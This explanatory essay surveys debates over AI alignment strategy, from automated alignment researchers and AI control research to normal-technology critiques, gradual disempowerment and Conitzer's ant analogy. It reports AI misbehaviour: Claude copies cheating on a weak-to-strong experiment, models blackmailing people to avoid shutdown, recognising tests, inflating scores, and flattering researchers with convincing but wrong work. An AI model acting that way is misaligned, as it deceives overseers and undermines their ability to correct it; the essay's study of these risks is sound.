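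The plan is now popular at the leading companies. Leike, who moved to Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was writing almost all of his colleagues' research code and doing most of the reading of model transcripts, and he expected the remaining progress to come in small steps. OpenAI said in September that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the self-improvement.

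### Does most of the danger come later?

In January 2025, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised one part of this strategy, control research, in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. Control research tries to prevent early transformative AI from causing a catastrophe, even if the AI is misaligned and attempts to get around its developer's safety measures. Wentworth noted that many researchers put the risk of a catastrophe at 2% to 20%, which is roughly how likely they think an early AI is to successfully turn against people. He thought that range was sensible for early AI, but he expected later, stronger systems to pose most of the danger.

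An early AI could contribute to that danger without rebelling. In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company asks its early AI how to align superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The alignment team has only worked on weaker models, and it can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The company concludes that it has solved the problem and lets its systems improve themselves, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

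The same thing could happen in many ways. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever arguments for ideas they already liked. If they asked it to criticise its own proposal, it might give a subtly flawed defence instead, because an argument that convinces a few researchers is easier to find than a real solution. Even if they correctly established that the AI was not deceiving anyone, its research could still be wrong.

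Wentworth doesn't think adding more steps between early AI and superintelligence would help. Each system would have to be aligned itself and also solve the alignment problem for the next one. He also doubts that lessons from weak systems will apply to stronger ones. For example, people can read the reasoning that today's models write out, but a much longer version might resemble the records of an entire simulated society. Nobody could read it all, and its contents might reveal little about its effects, just as a charity can discuss poverty constantly without reducing it.

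Shlegeris, a leading advocate of control research, replied that this was a reasonable account of the field's limits, but it did not convince him that control should get less than, say, 20% of all safety research. It seemed clearly worthwhile to him to stop a misaligned early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale, partly because an escape might push developers into building a superintelligence they could not control. He also said the field includes getting useful research out of an uncooperative AI, and he hoped to see more work on that. Such work would address one cause of bad alignment research, though not the honest mistakes that worry Wentworth most.

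About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects deliberate subversion by early AI to be either unlikely or easier to fix than other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. What o3 learned from its grader fits Wentworth's account slightly better, because a model that optimizes for a good grade could produce convincing but wrong research without deliberately subverting it. This doesn't settle whether more capable models will also subvert research deliberately.

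One reader of the exchange put numbers on it. People have to survive the period of early AI and then the arrival of superintelligence, so:

chance of survival = (1 − first risk) × (1 − second risk)

The reader set the first risk at 10% and the second at 99%, which gives a 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%, chance of survival. Suppose a billion dollars spent on control would halve the first risk to 5%, while the same money spent on aligning superintelligence would cut the second risk to 98%. Control would raise the chance of survival to 0.95%, and alignment would raise it to 1.8%. Alignment would help more because cutting the second risk by one percentage point doubles the chance of surviving superintelligence, from 1% to 2%. The table repeats the calculation with a second risk of 20%.

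| Second risk | Chance of survival with no extra spending | With the first risk halved | With the second risk cut by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 72% | 76% | 72.9% |

At 20% the ranking reverses, provided the money still cuts the second risk by only one point. But a large risk may be harder to reduce by a point than a small one. The reader had chosen the original cuts so that each roughly doubled the odds of surviving that period. If the money did the same in the new case, it would reduce the 20% risk to about 11%. The chance of survival would then be 80%, and aligning superintelligence would still be the better investment.

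The ranking depends on how much progress the money can buy as well as on where the risk lies. To do better than halving the first risk, work on superintelligence has to lower the second risk from 99% to below 98.94%, or from 20% to below 15.6%. Someone as pessimistic as Wentworth can therefore justify working on superintelligence even if progress is very slow, while someone who puts the second risk at 20% needs much better evidence that the work will succeed. The reader concluded that both kinds of research deserved billions.

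The calculation also treats the two risks as unrelated, whereas the rival strategy assumes safe early AI will help with superintelligence. If halving the first risk also gave people an automated researcher whose work cut the second risk from 99% to 98%, the chance of survival would be 1.9%, slightly higher than from working on superintelligence directly. Wentworth objects that people wouldn't get this benefit if they couldn't tell the AI's good research from its slop.

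### Why is alignment research hard to check?

Some alignment research is easy to check because it aims to improve a score, such as how often a model tells the truth under pressure. Carlsmith thinks much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, in which people may disagree about a result but can run another experiment. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy. An overall plan for building a safe superintelligence is partly conceptual, and people have often failed to agree on conceptual questions.

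Work by an AI may also need stricter checking than the same work by a person. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. If a superintelligence told the same story, the details would be weak evidence. A reviewer can also often assume that a human colleague was trying to get the answer right, but has less reason to assume this about an AI trained to please reviewers.

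Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of checking other kinds of research. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reproduce them with the model's help. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helped readers find them. The plan avoids circularity because people can build an AI physicist without first doing all the physics it will do. But Carlsmith is only "cautiously optimistic" that people can build an automated alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

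Automating the most measurable research already works to some extent. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a strong model using only a much weaker model's answers, a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of adjusting known methods. Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

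The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. But one of the top methods brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they set up this trial badly, though they also say such methods tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. Some copies also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem.

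Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, that even AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Before each new system is deployed, someone has to estimate how likely it is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Researchers can't measure this directly by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. People often misjudge this, so an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the kinds of mistakes they don't notice.

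An AI may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for.

Another problem is that many pieces of evidence can share the same error. Suppose ten papers conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10%. Copies of the same model are especially likely to share errors because they have the same training. Human scientists share errors too, but different groups can correct one another over time. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled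 through a substance called the aether, but physicists gave up the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. With alignment, researchers might discover a shared error only after people had deployed a misaligned system.

One good reply is to judge methods by tests chosen in advance rather than by reviewers' opinions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten known problems, including deception and flattering users. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and improved them using several tests for each problem, without seeing the test questions. The best methods also reduced the problem on a test Claude had not been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

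For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven. The conditions favored Claude, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

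These results show that AI can reduce alignment problems that people already know how to measure. They don't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' objections about problems that nobody can test for yet, or about how much evidence a good score provides about a superintelligence. When Claude worked with only one test, its improvements did not generalise, so even for measurable problems the outcome depended on people choosing a good set of tests.

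Leike also replies that people will be able to understand a human-level alignment researcher's work because it is in their own field. They could also ask the AI to repeat its most important experiments many times, which would catch flukes but not an error that every copy of the AI makes. Leike says his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge and made little progress. He thinks an automated researcher could still be very useful, because many areas of alignment research have measurable results, and a model without good judgement could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked.

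### Can people stay involved?

Conitzer worries that an automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work humans do, so he says that full automation "seems a contradiction in terms". He allows one possible exception, an AI that could simulate people so faithfully that it was in effect still consulting them. But nobody can build such an AI today, and a less faithful simulation would depend on what the AI had learned about people, which might be wrong. Conitzer welcomes some help from AI and thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if companies started self-improvement anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Over the previous two years, leading models had failed in new ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw, and he thinks people need to stay involved to deal with such surprises.

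The best reply is Carlsmith's distinction between automating the work and handing over responsibility for it. An AI could do every research task as well as the best humans while people still reviewed the results. They could intervene when they saw a problem without having to approve each step. People would therefore still contribute after building the automated researcher.

This answers the charge of contradiction, but people may have little influence in practice. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk" without a clear explanation. Experienced judges already tend to defer to such systems, even though the systems are simple and the job is familiar. People would find it harder still to overrule a superhuman AI's argument about an even more capable one. Anthropic's staff already have trouble reading everything their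 agents write, and a fast takeoff would give them far more to read in less time. Carlsmith himself says people must make enough time for the work, and restraint in developing more capable systems remains extremely important.

### Improving the methods along with the models

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, also argues for starting with weaker systems in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), but his case doesn't rely on an automated researcher to solve the problem. He expects future AGI and superintelligence to be largely scaled-up versions of today's models, so he thinks researchers can develop and test safety methods now and improve them with each new model. He doubts that a method will work on a superintelligence if it shows no sign of working on current systems, which is almost the reverse of Wentworth's view.

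Barak wants AI to help with safety research but gives two reasons not to wait for it to find the answer. He expects AI to improve unevenly and spread gradually, so by the time it is superhuman at safety research, people will already be using it in many places where it could do great harm. He also thinks safety will require many layers of protection, not one brilliant idea. An AI that is good at finding software flaws, for example, is of little use unless companies already have a secure way to send out fixes. Adopting a known solution can also take years. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used cryptographic function, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020.

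In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Barak writes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Alignment has kept improving even though people can no longer supervise everything reliably, partly because models rarely seem to collude and so can monitor one another. If models began to deceive people systematically, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

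Leike gives an example of this kind of progress. Several models from early 2025 would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down or replaced. After Anthropic added relatively simple training, such behaviour fell to almost zero in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, but Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the finished model was less aware of them and better behaved. This is better evidence for gradual correction than the fixes that users got around by switching languages, though it comes from systems whose work people can still read.

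Barak's approach depends on lessons from one generation of AI carrying over to the next. They would carry over less well if an intelligence explosion produced AI with a very different design, as Aschenbrenner expects, or if abilities suddenly outgrew the training meant to restrain them, as in Soares's sharp left turn. Time is also a problem. Barak notes that commercial aviation took 50 years to reduce its death rate about a hundredfold, and that AI developers won't have that long.

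Barak would have developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety work, to help it keep up. Safety researchers would then get more computing power as the company grew, even during a fast takeoff. But OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fixed share too, and the team had no agreed way to calculate that share and no power to make the company provide it.

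## Does the focus draw attention away from other dangers?

Researchers who start with superintelligence and those who start with weaker systems are mostly trying to prevent the same disaster: AI escaping human control. Some critics think this disaster is too unlikely or distant to deserve so much effort. Other critics expect AI to be just as dangerous when it does exactly what people tell it to do.

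### A technology like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) as an alternative to planning around superintelligence. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a better model changes little until companies build useful products with it, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. In 2016, for example, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them, according to Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*

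They also think power matters more than intelligence. An AI's power, meaning what it can change in the world, depends on money, equipment, permissions and other people's cooperation. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits on this power lie outside the AI, so improving its own design wouldn't remove them. A system might design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, but testing it on patients could still take 10 to 15 years.

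Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, because they think AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology alone doesn't determine human ability, because people keep acquiring better tools, including AI. That answer holds only for tasks where a person using AI does better than the AI alone.

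In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that their framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This was a small concession, since the 2025 guide had applied the argument even to self-improving AI. But he still doesn't expect self-improvement to lead automatically to superintelligence. A company might announce that an AI had built its own successor, even if the AI had only tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI would be a much greater achievement.

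Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to increase speed and efficiency, which a program can measure, more than creativity, which nobody knows how to test. Conitzer is more willing to credit AI with new research ideas, and has seen it produce one in mechanism design, a branch of economic theory.

Narayanan's group has also measured one reason for slow adoption. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same tasks, since a company can give it only those, but much less useful if its failures are unpredictable.

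However, the boxed scenario needs only one fast adopter, the developer itself. An AI company can use a model on its own code without persuading hospitals or waiting for new laws, and Claude's share of the research at Anthropic has grown rapidly. A system that breaks into a computer network also doesn't need its victims to adopt it. After a number of hacking incidents, Conitzer considers the risk to cybersecurity undeniable. Slow adoption gives workers and hospitals time to adjust, but it offers much less protection against an AI that gains access without permission.

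Narayanan and Kapoor also object to policies built around superintelligence, which they think would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argued that many of these policies would concentrate corporate and government power and make society less resilient. If a government lets only two companies train the strongest models and someone steals one, everyone else will have had little practice defending against it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly calls nonproliferation "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint.

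This is a good argument against some policies but a weak one against alignment research. A researcher who teaches a model to report its results honestly doesn't concentrate anyone's power. Narayanan and Kapoor see less need for such research because they think people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That is difficult to accept for the most capable systems, now that models can recognise tests and have rerun experiments to inflate their scores.

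### People whom AI already harms

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others, described large language models as stringing words together without understanding them. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, partly out of fear that people would lose control of them. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied that such fears draw attention away from what companies are already doing. They pointed to exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

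Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed the criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of futurist ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that these ideologies influence both the companies racing to build AGI and many of the people warning about it. They also object, independently of that history, that a system meant to do anything has no defined job, so nobody can say which tests would show that it is safe. They would rather have companies build tools with a stated purpose, an idea similar to Drexler's proposal for AI services.

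Other critics focus on who benefits from the predictions. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

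The experiments are good evidence of what people worry about after reading a headline. They didn't measure grants, research careers or legislators' time, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. A doctoral student who spends four years on the sharp left turn can't also spend them on biased hiring software. But a donor who funds that student because superintelligence might kill everyone may have no interest in hiring software, and might have funded work on pandemics instead. To show that the focus takes money from work on AI's current harms, critics would need to know what donors would have funded otherwise.

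The critics have a stronger case that work on today's harms is neglected. Some people work on superintelligence because they expect companies to fix today's failures anyway, to keep their customers, but the people AI harms are often not the customers. When an employer buys hiring software, an applicant it wrongly rejects may never learn that the employer used it. The software company has little commercial reason to correct that error, so work on such harms may be neglected too.

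### Catastrophe with obedient AI

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, believes that superintelligence could threaten human survival but doubts that alignment should be the main goal. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such a technology exists. Nobody knows of one today, but a superintelligence that sped up science might find one centuries before people otherwise would. Even an obedient superintelligence could then cause a disaster by helping someone who wanted one.

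A few people want a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, first predicted the apocalypse, and its leaders then tried to bring it about. The cult made the nerve agent sarin, and its attacks killed dozens of people but fell far short of its aims. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

An aligned system would refuse to help people who want to cause harm, but every other system of similar ability would have to refuse too. Suppose 20 developers have such systems and each has a 95% chance of keeping its safeguards intact. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Safeguards are especially easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made one such model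 far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

Nielsen thinks this problem will persist because it is easier to build a system that seeks the truth than to agree on which truths it should withhold. Armed forces, for instance, are unlikely to accept the limits that suit a consumer product. Nielsen also thinks alignment work may increase the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. Companies will pay for safety that helps them sell AI, but they will underfund the defences that protect everyone.

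One reader of Nielsen's essay replied that developers could align a superintelligence with a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People had thought of a nuclear chain reaction well before they discovered fission, the reader noted, so a superintelligence should also be able to foresee dangerous technologies. Another reader argued that imperfect human defences only delay disaster, whereas an aligned superintelligence could provide lasting safety. These replies are more convincing if one aligned system is far ahead of the rest, as it might be after a rapid takeoff inside one company. If many developers reach the same level within months, one system's good principles will not restrain the others.

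*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without anyone intending it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces people in more roles, institutions have less reason to serve them, and competition puts pressure on any institution that holds back from using AI. For example, a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue comes from a few AI companies, it loses much of that reason and has less to fear from a strike. The companies can then use their wealth to influence laws, making the change harder for citizens to reverse.

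In this account, people lose influence because nobody needs them, so aligning every AI with its owner wouldn't solve the problem. Narayanan similarly thinks it would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy if AI owned and ran companies and hired and fired people, whether or not the AI was aligned. Citizens with trustworthy AI advisers might see the danger earlier and vote for laws that protect their influence, but they would have to do so while their votes still mattered.

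In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn that someone could use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to arise before that of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier when AI is helping people who already have considerable power. A would-be dictator normally needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to take part, but perfectly obedient AI would not refuse.

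Whether alignment helps prevent a developer from seizing power depends on whose intentions the AI follows. The usual definition of alignment includes both developers' intentions and humanity's, and these conflict if a developer wants to rule everyone else. A reliable method for giving an AI any chosen goal would help that developer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI advisers could refuse to advance a politician's narrow self-interest, and that developers could start setting such standards now. But whoever controls the AI might be able to remove them.

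MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI, so that no small group has it alone. This partly conflicts with what Nielsen's argument requires, since each additional developer or user is another possible source of dangerous knowledge. They would therefore spread access widely but still keep people from learning how to design biological weapons. That might work for an AI service whose owner can block requests, but it is much harder for a model people can download and retrain.

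### Which kind of superintelligence?

Even researchers who consider loss of control the greatest danger may have different systems in mind. Conitzer's working group on recursive self-improvement had this difficulty, as its members imagined three different levels of outcome. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list of conditions, and the others entered widely varying conditions in a spreadsheet.

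The right precautions depend on the level AI would reach through rapid self-improvement. If it stays mostly in the digital world, better security for software and automated laboratories would be sensible. If it runs factories and robots for reasons people can follow, they could examine those reasons, given enough time. At the most extreme level, people could not understand its plans, so their approval would mean very little. Conitzer doesn't know who has thought seriously about which level AI would reach.

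Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, works through the extreme case with his example of humans who serve ants. The ants have to say what they want in terms of their own concepts, and every approach goes wrong in some way:

- The ants reward humans for killing anteaters. The humans breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies, so that they can kill them and earn the reward. The ants could not have anticipated this, because they have no concept of a farm.
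- The ants allow humans only to give them information. The humans can tell them where food is, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants.
- The ants allow only actions they can recognise. The humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal drug.
- The ants make their hills sacred. The humans colonise the galaxy to protect them, but the ants can never leave Earth, because that would mean changing the hills.
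- The humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, and spaceship engineers carry out its decision.

Several of these resemble real proposals, such as AI that only answers questions or AI that learns what people want from their behaviour. The last is especially awkward because ants that could understand space travel would be very different creatures, and the council may therefore be acting on its own ideas of what is good for ants.

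Some people doubt that humans could ever be in the ants' position. Ants have no science or language like ours, whereas people might understand anything given enough time and a good explanation. Conitzer isn't sure, because after a century of quantum physics, people can predict experimental results but still have little intuitive understanding of them.

The more modest AI that Conitzer thinks many alignment researchers have in mind could take several forms. It might be only slightly better than the best human experts, or far ahead of people in a few fields and weak in others. It might imitate people very well without understanding much, or it might be able to build a superintelligence without being one. A method that helps people check an AI's reasoning could be valuable in several of these cases but useless if the AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. If researchers say only that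 they are working on superintelligence, readers can't tell how far their results apply.

This criticism is a better reason to make the research clearer than to abandon the subject. Conitzer thinks the approaches that are easiest to test today are relatively unlikely to work for superintelligence, and that aligning one may require answering some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts it could discover for itself. But he also thinks less capable AI could threaten human survival, so research on it can be worthwhile even if it doesn't solve the problem for superintelligence.

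Uncertainty about the outcome also makes it hard to decide whether to start self-improvement. Conitzer models two developers who would each gain 1 by starting it. Each process started would do expected damage d to both developers. If only one starts, it gets 1 − d and the other gets −d. If both start, each gets 1 − 2d.

If d is below 1, a developer gains by starting, whatever the other does. If d is below 0.5, both end up better off than if neither had started. If d is between 0.5 and 1, each still has a reason to start, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If d is above 1, starting harms even the developer that does it.

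The result changes if a second process adds no damage, perhaps because one would be enough to destroy everything. If the damage, d, is 1.5, a developer that expects its rival to start loses 0.5 by starting too and 1.5 by holding back, so it starts. If each trusted the other not to start, both would hold back and get 0. Developers who disagree about the likely damage may therefore disagree about whether they need a binding agreement, mutual trust or no restraint.

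### Which problems can wait?

People who focus on alignment answer most of these criticisms by arguing that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so the other problems won't matter, while an aligned one can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems but not for others, and propose a way to tell them apart.

A problem can wait if it won't do serious harm before an aligned superintelligence can help with it, and if the best opportunities to solve it will still exist by then. By this test, biased hiring software can't wait, because it is already harming people. People should also ask whether work today could bring the superintelligence's help sooner, improve it, or give more people access to it.

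The search for new drugs could partly wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if AI soon makes the search dramatically faster, finding candidates by hand now will help only people who need them before that AI arrives. Suppose researchers would take ten years to find a drug by hand, and a future AI could find it within a few weeks. If that AI arrives in three years, the manual search gains nothing. If it arrives in 30 years, the manual search makes the drug available about 20 years sooner.

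The answer is different for clinical trials, which superintelligence might not be able to shorten much. New rules and institutions can take years to set up, so people who want faster trials once AI finds the drugs should start that work before then.

Some problems can't wait until superintelligence is built, such as getting the United States and China to agree to share power. Before either country knows which will build superintelligence first, both might promise that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources more than a 20% chance of having all of it. For example, if the value of a share rises with its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

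A superintelligence aligned with the winner wouldn't necessarily restore the balance, because it would pursue what the winner wanted. The countries would therefore have to negotiate the agreement beforehand. They would also need more than a promise, because they would have to enforce the agreement against a winner that had become much stronger than the other party.
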